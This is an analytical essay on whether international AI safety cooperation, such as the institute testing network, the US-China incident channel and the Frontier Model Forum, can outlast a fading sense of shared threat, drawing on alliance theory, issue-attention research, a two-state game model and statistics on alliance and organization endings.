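# Will international AI safety cooperation survive a fading sense of shared threat?

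## What the question asks, and what counts as a shared threat

International AI safety cooperation is the joint work of governments, scientists and companies to understand and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, after the sudden success of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, alarmed many officials. The cooperation may end if that alarm fades, and officials' alarm has already died down once. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, drew up a code of conduct that asked AI developers to test their systems for biological threats. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". Concern rose again in 2026. These shifts already provide some evidence, in both directions,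 on whether the cooperation depends on fear and what remains of it when the fear recedes.

Some of the cooperation is joint testing. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, though the British and American ones have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. A network of these institutes was founded in 2024, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one exercise in which Britain, Singapore and Japan led tests of AI agents, which are systems that can plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. The tests covered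 leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

Governments also pay for shared science. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, they asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI, and the result is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. A newer form of cooperation is warning one another of incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Companies also cooperate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to June 2026 testimony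 by its director, Meserole (2026). The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* records that in March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, about attackers, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

These memberships differ. China nominated an expert to the scientific panel and shares the incident channel with the United States, but it is outside the testing network. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the panel's published list. All six companies in the forum are American. Each arrangement's survival has to be considered separately, because a change of position by one government would affect only some of them.

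### Enemies and hazards

A shared threat is a danger that two or more parties each believe would harm them and that none of them can remove alone. The definition includes belief because governments act on perceived risk, meaning how likely and how bad decision-makers think a danger is. Perceived risk can fall while the real danger stays the same or grows.

Some shared threats are external adversaries, as the Soviet Union was for the members of NATO. Others are common hazards, dangers that the parties' own conduct produces, such as a nuclear reactor accident or an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

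Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, draws a matching distinction between alliances, which protect their members against outsiders, and arms control and collective security, which protect participants from one another. He cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who holds that allies combine their forces mainly to face an outside enemy, not to keep the peace among themselves. Duffield warns that definitions covering both kinds of arrangement can include almost any security arrangement between states.

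AI safety cooperation is mostly like arms control. When the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents, each is guarding against what might go wrong in the other's labs as well as its own. The comparison is imperfect because some of the work addresses threats from outside the cooperating parties. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labor market. Malicious use involves criminals and hostile hackers, whom the companies' agreement explicitly covers.

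One could argue that AI itself is the enemy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants states to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement to wartime coalitions of rivals, from the Greek cities that united against Persia to the Allies of the Second World War. It concedes that AI is not an external threat as a hostile state is, but adds that a data center full of artificial geniuses can easily be imagined as a hostile foreign power. That could be a fair description of the world after people have lost control of AI. Until then, the comparison with Persia fails where cooperation is hardest, because the danger comes from laboratories that the would-be coalition partners own, license or invest in.

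The difference matters because most research on what happens after a threat recedes is about alliances, including Stephen Walt's influential theory that states join forces against common threats. An ally gains nothing from its enemy's strength, but an AI developer, or the state that hosts it, gains a great deal from the activity that creates the hazard. When perceived risk falls, allies have less need to cooperate, while parties to an AI agreement have a reason to resume the conduct they had restrained. An adversary also regularly reminds people of its presence through troop movements and speeches, whereas years may pass between AI accidents with no visible sign of the hazard.

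But a common hazard may be a more lasting reason to cooperate. An enemy can collapse within a couple of years, as the Soviet Union did, while the risk of a reactor accident lasts as long as there are reactors. It is hard to say in advance which of these effects is larger. Findings about alliances are a better guide to how institutions behave after a threat has gone than to how quickly it will go. The categories also overlap. Duffield notes that NATO also reassured its members about a reunited Germany, a task directed at its own members, as in arms control.

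### Four ways a threat fades

In the simplest case, the sense of shared threat fades because the danger is gone. In the 1930s China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist the Japanese invasion. Japan surrendered in 1945, and MIRI dates the end of their united front to 1946. "Coalitions only last so long as their threat does," MIRI writes. That is fine for a coalition with no other purpose. But a common hazard rarely goes away like this, because it returns whenever the parties resume the conduct that caused it.

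People can also become less focused on one danger because another seems more urgent, even if the first is as likely as before. In June 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked China's progress above other AI risks, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Someone can hold that view without thinking AI accidents have become less likely, if they believe that precautions take time and that China will use that time. These priorities can change again quickly. By November Bessent was arguing that the two countries had to work together to reduce the risks of AI even as they competed, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

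Successful prevention can undermine support for further prevention by making the danger look exaggerated. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers in the 1990s feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the effort had been unnecessary. The repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been small. Skeptics could point to countries such as Italy, which prepared late and also had little trouble. If years pass without an AI catastrophe, it will be just as hard to tell whether precautions worked or the danger was small.

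Finally, attention can simply move on. The usual term for the attention that decision-makers give a danger at a given time is its salience, and salience can drop with no change in the danger, or even in what people believe about it. The standard account of how this happens is the issue-attention cycle, which the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) set out in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs described five stages:

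1. A bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events bring sudden alarm, together with confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, others suppress the thought and others get bored. By now some newer issue is usually reaching the alarm stage.
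5. The problem settles into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs's example of the last stage was poverty. Television coverage of the riots of the mid-1960s had drawn national attention to it. By 1972 public attention had shifted, but the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the center of President Johnson's War on Poverty, was still running programs on a budget far too small for the task. Downs wrote that bodies created at the height of concern "almost always persist". But Congress replaced this one in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the programs continued elsewhere in the government.

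Only some problems go through the cycle. Downs thought these tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack any lasting power to excite. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have suffered directly from a failure of advanced AI and many use it or profit from it. It is doubtful that AI meets the third, because new models and incidents arrive every few weeks, giving it more chances to regain attention than poverty had. A warning shot, meaning an event that falls short of catastrophe but makes a future danger vivid to decision-makers, can send an issue back from what Downs called the twilight to the stage of alarm.

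Downs wrote about the American public and domestic problems, and he relied on his own perception of events, not measurements. Petersen, in the *Journal of Strategic Security*, extends the model to foreign policy and terrorism. Polling on the environment, Downs's main case, supports him only in part. According to *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, Americans had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the country's biggest problems, but their support for protecting the environment had lasted.

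For a more systematic test, Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, recording each time an organization began, ended or replaced another. In almost every policy area, changes clearly peaked in one decade, during or just after the height of public concern. Activity then fell, but seldom to its earlier level. In five areas with peaks in the middle of the period, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity was what Peters and Hogwood call succession, in which a new body replaces an old one and takes over similar problems or clients. In commerce and labor, successions made up 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s.

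Peters and Hogwood also pointed out that Downs had left it unclear whether people realize the costs before or after the government acts. If they realize them afterwards, the early interest has already produced programs and agencies, which don't dissolve on their own when interest wanes. AI followed this more favorable order, because governments set up the institutes and their network in 2023 and 2024, before the mood changed. But the study covered agencies of a single state, which had their own staff and budgets and often a statute behind them. A network of institutes from ten jurisdictions has much less to hold it in place. A count of reorganizations also doesn't show whether the agencies were still useful.

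### Three grades of survival

Persistence means that an arrangement survives after the conditions that created it have changed, and it has three degrees. The arrangement may still exist, with a name, a legal basis and perhaps an office. It may still work, meaning that people go on doing the testing, publishing or warning it was set up for. And its commitments may still bind, meaning that members keep their promises even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

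One of these can continue without the others. In Duffield's summary, some of the scholars who expected NATO to wither after the Cold War allowed that it might continue to exist "on paper" but cease to be effective. The testing network still does work, but little of it is binding. The UK government announced that the network would drop "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, citing long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Under the new name, the members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice in testing AI models. The guide makes recommendations to outside evaluators, who face no consequences for ignoring it.

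Names and organization charts are poor evidence of whether work has changed or stayed the same. Peters and Hogwood point out that reorganizations often change an agency's structure but not its work, and that the US Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to the environment while hardly changing its structure.

Commitments can lapse even when the parties that made them are still active. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge to limit the harm that AI might do to elections, for instance by improving tools that detect AI-generated content. Many of them published progress reports. The pledge expired at the end of the year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference. The companies could keep using the same tools, but the accord no longer committed them to do so.

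Whether a commitment binds is the hardest of these things to observe. Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, and a company that tests a model it would have tested anyway hasn't shown that its promise binds it. The evidence comes from cases where keeping the promise puts the company at a disadvantage, such as when a competitor is about to release a better model. Similarly, a warning channel is untested until someone has to send bad news through it.

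## Why a shared threat holds cooperation together, and what can replace it

Even in quiet years, members of an alliance give up some freedom of action and, as Duffield notes, can become dependent on their partners. The best-known account of why they accept this is balance-of-threat theory, which the American political scientist Stephen Walt developed in the 1980s.

In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt argued that states ally against the most threatening state, not necessarily the strongest, as an older theory held. Threat depends on a state's overall power, how near it is, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. The older theory doesn't fit the Cold War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all chose the American side. The Soviet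 Union was poorer, but it was close to them, kept a huge army and professed a hostile ideology. Walt also tested his theory on the choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and found that it explained them better than power alone.

Intentions are a matter of judgment, so people can talk a threat up or down. Walt quotes a French director of the World Bank who said early in the Cold War that the Communists were doing Europe a great service because fear of them was bringing in American help. "We must keep up this indispensable Communist scare," the director added.

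If threats create alliances, alliances should weaken when any of the four components of threat falls. In *Why alliances endure or collapse*, Walt (1997) explains that this can happen when the enemy loses power or comes to seem less hostile. Alliances can also weaken when members find other ways to protect themselves. Victory can end an alliance quickly. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece defeated Turkey together in May 1913 and soon turned on one another.

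Alliances can also fail while the threat stays the same. Members may begin to doubt that their partners are able or willing to help. Politicians may win support at home by attacking the alliance, as New Zealand's left did in the 1980s when it barred American warships unless the United States certified that they carried no nuclear weapons. Walt points out that New Zealand gave up little by doing this, because the United States stayed in the Pacific and New Zealand still benefited from its protection.

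Walt names several things that can keep an alliance going after its enemy is gone. A strong leader may pay more than its share, or may fear that dropping one ally would cast doubt on its other promises. Interest groups may profit from the alliance, its organization may be elaborate, and its members may have come to share an identity. He expected these factors to slow an alliance's decline more than prevent it. He warned that an alliance can look healthy after its members' interests have diverged, as long as ministers keep meeting and issuing communiqués on schedule, and that the members may discover the divergence only in a crisis. Walt doesn't weight the factors, so his list can't be used to predict whether they will outweigh the forces pulling an alliance apart. That question calls for statistical work such as *Premature Alliance Termination*.

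### How institutions outlast their causes

Other scholars gave institutions a larger role. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked whether the main institutions of the world economy, which the United States had sponsored after 1945, could survive the decline of American dominance. He called these institutions regimes, meaning the principles, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area, such as trade. He argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so a regime may keep working in conditions under which states could not have founded it. Keohane was writing about the decline of a leading power, but his argument also applies to the fading of a shared threat. Ten governments may need a scare to agree on a testing network, but much less to keep it running.

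Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party's selfish policy happens to suit the others, while cooperation requires at least one party to change its policy. By this standard, a company that tests a model it would have tested anyway is in harmony with its competitors rather than cooperating with them.

This account can be made to fit any institution that survives. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, was also costly to build, and its members dissolved it. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, objected that observers can too easily conclude that an institution was worth preserving because states preserved it. She tried to make the argument predictive by looking at an institution's assets, meaning the rules, procedures and capabilities it has built up. Specific assets suit one purpose or relationship, while general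 assets can serve new ones. She gives the example of American forces in the Pacific, whose naval bases are useful only for nearby conflicts but whose aircraft carriers can go elsewhere. She counts an institution's ways of exchanging information and reaching decisions among its general assets.

Wallander's other distinction is more useful for AI. Some assets, such as joint war plans against a particular army, help states face a deliberate enemy. Others help them manage instability and mistrust, even between states that may mean each other no harm. War plans lose their value once the enemy is gone, but arrangements that let states see what their neighbors are doing stay useful because mistrust doesn't need an enemy. An alliance that has only war plans should therefore disappear with the threat, a prediction that can be tested against NATO's history. By the same reasoning, safety institutes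 should find it easier to justify methods for checking whether an AI agent follows instructions, which any buyer or regulator can use, than a specialized team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

Institutions also employ people whose careers depend on them. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, argues that organizations tend strongly to preserve themselves. In Duffield's summary of his work, officials can resist change, insist that the organization is still necessary, or propose new tasks for it. But McCalla adds that NATO, which its member governments fund, survives only as long as they want it to.

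Years of working together may also change what officials want. People from different countries may come to see problems alike and eventually think of themselves as one community, a process scholars call socialization. Walt doubted that such feelings could hold states together once their interests clashed. He noted that allied leaders routinely exaggerate their friendship, as when American leaders in the Second World War portrayed Stalin as the benevolent "Uncle Joe". Duffield finds some evidence that service in NATO changed officials' views, but no clear effect on their governments' policies.

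Rafferty (2000) combined these ideas in *Alliances as Institutions*, arguing that institutions make an alliance harder to leave and also create norms that inspire a kind of loyalty. When an alliance performs well, its members give it new tasks if they are loyal to it and leave it unchanged if they are not. When it performs poorly, loyal members cut it down to save it, and members without that loyalty dissolve it. An AI arrangement would be hard to place in this scheme, because nobody can easily judge how well a body prevents something that has never happened.

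### A two-state illustration

A small model can show how fear and institutions substitute for each other. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states can each restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of R. A state that races alone gets a larger prize, T, but believes that racing has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which would cost it L. Its expected payoff from racing alone is therefore T − pL. It will keep to mutual restraint only if R is at least as large as this, which means

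p ≥ (T − R) / L.

Suppose R is 100, T is 120 and L is 400. The temptation to race, T − R, is 20, and the threshold is 20/400, or 5 percent. A catastrophe harms both states, whichever one causes it, and for simplicity its probability is the same whether one state races or both do. Before the expected loss from a catastrophe is subtracted, a state gets 80 if both race and 20 if it restrains while the other races. The table gives one state's expected payoffs. In the last column, a state that breaks an agreement the other is keeping also loses 12.

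| Outcome for one state | p = 10% | p = 3% | p = 3%, exit cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| It races alone | 80 | 108 | 96 |
| Both race | 40 | 68 | 68 |
| It restrains alone | −20 | 8 | 8 |

When p is 10 percent, the states are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Fear makes mutual restraint possible, since it is the best outcome for both states and neither gains by breaking it. But fear doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is also stable. A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing (40) than by restraining alone (−20).

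When p falls to 3 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state now does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 108 instead of 100 if its rival holds back, and 68 instead of 8 if its rival races. So both race and get 68 each, when they could have had 100 each if both had held back. Both still think racing is risky, but the risk is now too small to outweigh the gain from racing.

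An exit cost is what a party loses by leaving an arrangement or breaking its terms, such as access to shared data or to a market. An exit cost of X lowers the threshold to (T − R − X)/L. With X at 12, the threshold is 8/400, or 2 percent, so this bargain survives the fall from 10 percent to 3 percent that broke the first one.

The surviving bargain is fragile, though. At 10 percent and with no exit cost, a state should restrain itself if it is at least 75 percent sure the other will. At 3 percent with the exit cost, it has to be about 94 percent sure, because it gains only 4 more by honoring the agreement than by breaking it, but still loses 60 if it is cheated. Monitoring therefore matters more as fear fades.

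The least worried party decides the outcome. Suppose there is no exit cost and one state puts p at 10 percent while the other puts it at 3. Their average, 6.5 percent, is above the threshold, but the second state will race anyway. If the first state foresees this, it will race too, because it expects 40 from racing and −20 from holding back. An average level of concern, across governments or in a survey of officials, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agreement will last. That depends on each party's concern relative to its own temptation to race. A state that stood to gain 40 by racing, for example, would need to put p at 10 percent or more to keep cooperating.

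High exit costs can discourage states from leaving an agreement, but they may also stop states from joining. A state that suspects its partner of secretly racing but can't prove it may have to bear the exit cost to leave. If that cost is high enough, the state is stuck in the table's bottom row. When p is 3 percent, joining is better than mutual racing only if the state puts the chance of getting stuck below about 35 percent, and when p is 10 percent, that limit rises to 50 percent. States are therefore likely to accept binding terms most readily while they are frightened, and a government that waits for calmer times to negotiate them may find no partners.

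A penalty for leaving an agreement works only if the other party still cares enough to impose it, and that party may have lost its fear too. If leaving means losing useful data or trained staff, the loss happens whether or not anyone is still alarmed.

### Two arguments against racing

Two recent papers use similar reasoning to argue that restraint can serve a state's own interests. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race toward superintelligence or pause. They assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They hold that probability fixed and vary the perceived loss from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. This has much the same effect as varying the probability,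 because in both papers' models a state's choice depends on the probability times the loss.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. If both states think the harm would be very great, each pauses regardless of what the other does. They call this Safe Harmony, and it is also harmony in Keohane's sense, since no agreement is needed. If both think the harm would be small, both race. Between these extremes are a stag hunt and an uneven case in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

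Their formulas give a wide range of conditions in which states would pause together but not alone. If two equally capable states face a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, each will keep to a joint pause if it considers catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but will pause alone only if that ratio reaches about 8.9. Institutions can contribute most between these thresholds, where each state would hold back if it could trust the other. Reducing the winner's advantage over the loser by 30 percent also helps, because it lowers the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8.

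If one state has a lead that would win it the contest 73 percent of the time when both behave alike, its threshold for a joint pause falls to about 0.4, and the laggard's rises to 2.8. The leader has less need to rush, while the laggard's best chance of winning is to cut corners. So the laggard may be more likely to abandon cooperation, even if both states fear a catastrophe equally.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a stag hunt by a less mathematical route. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task.) They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. They then make three changes:

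- Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war.
- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the others. Its lead may be too small, and rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centers.
- Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the dangers and may reduce the risk of war.

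The first change makes racing look worse but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The second removes the extra reward for racing alone, and the third makes restraint clearly better if the other state restrains itself too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thus rely on doubts about the prize as well as fear of the hazard, and those doubts could outlast the fear. But much of the value they assign to cooperation comes from reducing danger. Without that fear, the payoff for mutual restraint would fall back to about 3, the same as for racing alone, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

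They also consider enforcement, which works like an exit cost, and verification, which lets a state check that its rival is keeping its word. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher option, in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this works only if the main players already share certain beliefs about how dangerous or decisive the technology is. If so, deterrence can't replace a shared sense of threat, because it depends on one.

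The two papers are more persuasive about what states should do at a given level of fear than about what happens when that level changes. Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states and model their contest as a single move, leaving different beliefs and repeated play, among other extensions, to future work. They argue that the perceived harm from catastrophe is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than critics think. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024: open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit, the new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Their model may well be right that growing fear makes a pause rational, but it also implies that a pause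 could become irrational again if the fear receded.

### How far the theory carries over to AI

Walt developed his theory to explain alliances, so it needs some adjustment to apply to AI safety cooperation, which is mostly closer to arms control.

An AI system that might one day escape control has no army on the border and no record of aggression for governments to interpret. Two of Walt's four components of threat still apply fairly well, because institutes can test how powerful a model is and how much damage it could do. Proximity hardly matters, since a failure in one country's laboratory could harm everyone. Governments cannot assess such a system's intentions until it exists, and even then people may not be able to tell what they are.

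But the intentions of rival states still matter. An American official applying Walt's criteria would see China as a threat because of its power, offensive capability and perceived intentions, while uncontrolled AI is a more abstract danger. Taken literally, balance-of-threat theory predicts that the United States will cooperate with its allies against China more readily than with China against AI. Bessent's ranking of the dangers in June 2026 fits that prediction. His argument in November that the two countries had to work together fits it less well, so the theory is at best a guide to how rivalry influences cooperation.

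Misjudgments about a hazard also last longer than misjudgments about an enemy. Walt observed that confusion about Hitler's aims vanished once events made them plain. Events may not make the dangers of AI as plain until there is a serious accident, and until then officials depend heavily on test results. A government that closes its testing institute may therefore become less worried simply because it has stopped testing.

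The parties to an AI agreement create the hazard themselves, so a quiet period is hard to interpret, as it was after the year-2000 repairs. In the two-state model, p is the probability of catastrophe if anyone races, but while an agreement holds, governments see only how often things go wrong when everyone shows restraint. By contrast, when an enemy withdraws its troops, its neighbors really are safer. Walt's picture of allies who sensibly part once the danger has passed therefore doesn't apply to an AI agreement, which might break up because of its own success.

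The institutional side of the theory is less affected by this difference. As long as each party's conduct endangers the other, both need to know what the other is doing, and Wallander thought this kind of need would outlast an enemy. One of Walt's reasons for leaving an alliance is that a state with nuclear weapons may decide it can manage without allies. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because a state that makes its own AI systems safe can still be harmed by an accident in a rival's.

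Finally, restraint has a commercial cost. Military alliances cost money too, but much of it goes to armed forces and weapons makers, which gives them a reason to defend the alliance. Walt's point about domestic interests also applies to AI, but there the wealthiest interest groups stand to gain from ending restraint.

The temptation to leave an agreement also tends to grow as AI becomes more valuable. If it rises from 20 to 40 in the illustration, the threshold doubles to 10 percent, and the loss of 12 from leaving lowers that only to 7 percent, compared with 2 percent before. An agreement could then collapse even though nobody had become less afraid. Agreements that require little, such as sharing test methods or warning of incidents, create little temptation and may survive with hardly any fear. An agreement to hold back a profitable model would need a great deal of fear, or losses from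 leaving that grow along with the profits.

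## What the statistics show about alliances and organizations

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun estimated how much several of Walt's reasons for the end of alliances matter, using 304 alliances that pairs of states formed between 1816 and 1989. They left out alliances with more than two members, such as NATO, because members may leave on different dates. They also left out pure nonaggression pacts, which require no active coordination. Leaving out these pacts limits how far the results apply to AI, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a dangerous technology would look more like a nonaggression pact than a defense treaty.

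### How 304 alliances ended

| What happened | Alliances | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke or renounced it early | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members replaced its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It ran to its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| It was still in force in 2001, or continued under a new treaty with the same obligations | 44 | |

The alliances in the first two rows, 59 percent of the sample, ended after at least one government decided to change course. Leeds and Savun call these premature endings. The alliances that ran to their scheduled end had the shortest average life, so a long life is weak evidence that the members kept their promises.

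An alliance can end in only one of these ways, so Leeds and Savun used competing-risks analysis, which is also suited to medical studies. If a patient in a heart disease study dies of cancer, the researchers record only that heart disease had not killed the patient by that date. Similarly, Poland's alliance with Britain drops out of the data in 1939, when Germany conquered Poland, and does not count as a broken promise. Leeds and Savun first analyzed all premature endings together, then analyzed broken alliances and renegotiated ones separately.

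Threat was harder to measure. Earlier researchers had often used a state's past military disputes, but a successful alliance prevents disputes, so a lack of them doesn't prove that the danger has gone. Only 90 of the 304 treaties named an enemy. Leeds and Savun instead listed each member's neighbors and the major powers for each year. They removed the member's allies and any state with a similar foreign policy, then added up the power of the rest, using an index based on armed forces, industry and population. They recorded a fall in threat if the total for either member was more than 30 percent lower than when the alliance began.

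### What made alliances end early

The results are changes in the hazard rate, which is the risk that an alliance still in existence ends in the next period, here a year. With the other factors held constant, the hazard of a premature ending was higher by

- 62 percent after a fall in external threat to either member;
- 88 percent after either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 percent, in either direction;
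- 53 percent after a marked change in either member's political institutions, such as a move from autocracy toward democracy;
- 226 percent in a year when either member formed a new alliance with an outsider.

Leeds and Savun think the last figure is probably misleading, because some states look for new allies when they already want to leave their old alliance.

A hazard that is 62 percent higher does not mean a 62 percent chance of ending. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an alliance has a 54 percent chance of lasting ten years if the threat stays the same. If the hazard is 1.62 times as high throughout, the chance of lasting is

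0.54^1.62 ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

If the threat is lower from the start, the risk of ending rises from about 6 percent a year to between 9 and 10 percent, assuming it is spread evenly over the decade. If the threat falls only halfway through, the chance of lasting ten years is about 45 percent. The risk rises most when changes coincide, because the model multiplies their effects. With a lower threat, a power shift and a change of institutions all present from the start, the hazard is about 4.7 times as high, and the chance of lasting ten years falls to about 6 percent.

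In the separate analyses, a fall in threat had no statistically clear effect on whether a member broke the alliance, and its link with renegotiation was somewhat clearer but still weak. A power shift more than doubled the risk that a member would break the alliance. States that feel safer may prefer to renegotiate an alliance, while those whose relative strength has changed may be more likely to break it, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle this. Only about half of the renegotiated alliances ended up with weaker obligations, so renegotiation does not always mean decline.

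If AI agreements behave like alliances, shifts in power may threaten them as much as fading fear. Countries' relative AI capabilities can change within months, when one country's companies release a much better model or lose access to advanced chips.

The evidence on threat is weaker than the headline figure makes it look. Leeds and Savun tried cutoffs between 10 and 50 percent for what counts as a fall in threat. Falling threat went with more premature endings of alliances at every cutoff, but the result was statistically significant only at 30 percent. Even at that cutoff, the margin of error for the increase in premature endings runs from about 14 percent to about 132 percent. They describe their measure as "quite approximate and probably very noisy". Noise tends to hide real effects, so the true figure could be higher. But reporting the cutoff with the clearest result makes a chance finding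 more likely.

The measure also tracks only the strength of unfriendly states, not beliefs about them, so it would not change if a government stopped worrying about an enemy that was as strong as ever. With AI, the main concern is that governments will stop worrying in the same way while the danger remains.

In an earlier study, from 1997, the political scientist D. Scott Bennett tested the related idea that alliances end when the balance of power between allies and enemies changes. According to Leeds and Savun, he found no support for it. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Bennett looked at changes within five-year periods and identified enemies by their past disputes, while Leeds and Savun compared each year with the year the alliance began. Still, a link that appears with one measure and one cutoff gives only moderate support to Walt's theory.

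### What treaty terms changed

Leeds and Savun also examined the terms that governments had written into their treaties.

| Feature of the treaty | Risk that a member breaks it | Chance that the members renegotiate it |
|---|---|---|
| It also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower | No clear effect |
| It requires ratification | No clear effect | 60% lower (weak evidence) |
| It has a fixed term or rules for ending it | No clear effect | 168% higher |
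| It requires more peacetime military coordination | 102% higher for each step on a three-level scale | No clear effect |

The first result fits the idea that governments are less likely to leave an agreement if they would lose other benefits. If a treaty also covers trade or a border settlement, a government that breaks the military promise may lose those terms too. An AI agreement that also gave its members access to chips or scientific data might gain some of the same protection against members leaving.

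A fixed term is better described as a way to update an agreement than to protect it. It gives governments a regular chance to adjust a bargain that no longer suits them, but it didn't make broken promises less common.

The last row shows that alliances with joint commands and bases were more likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun had expected these arrangements to hold allies together, as Wallander's account of institutional assets would suggest. They have no clear explanation, but suggest that some ambitious treaties fail early, in disputes over how to carry them out. For example, Syria and Libya agreed in 1980 to merge their armed forces completely, but soon disagreed over the details. An AI treaty that required shared laboratories or joint control of data centers might run into the same trouble before its benefits appeared.

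The risk of violation was also 55 percent lower for alliances with democratic members and 59 percent lower for alliances between a major power and a minor one. An agreement between the United States and China would have less of this protection, since both are major powers and only one is a democracy.

### How often international organizations die

International organizations are in some ways a closer comparison for AI safety cooperation than alliances, because many of them manage common problems and have no enemy. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020) followed 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216, about 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2016, although scholars had long assumed that such organizations rarely die.

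Her data cover only bodies with a written charter, at least three member states and a permanent staff or secretariat. That excludes arrangements between two governments, such as the US-China incident channel, and anything companies set up, such as the Frontier Model Forum. The testing network comes closer to qualifying, but it is a loose association of national institutes.

Shocks cause many organizations to end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculated the share that ended per decade: 35 percent around the First World War, 27 percent around the Second, 22 percent during the Great Depression and 18 percent around the end of the Cold War. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1988, the share was between 6 and 8 percent. One exception is the early 1950s, which she classes as calm but which had a rate of 19 percent.

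Most of these shocks were the opposite of a fading threat, since wars make governments more fearful. Wars destroy organizations by setting members against one another, cutting off money and travel, or removing the powerful state that an organization served. A few deaths do fit the pattern of a fading threat. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization and the Asian and Pacific Council, both set up to contain communism, dissolved in the 1970s after the United States and China had improved their relations. Few other organizations dissolved in that period.

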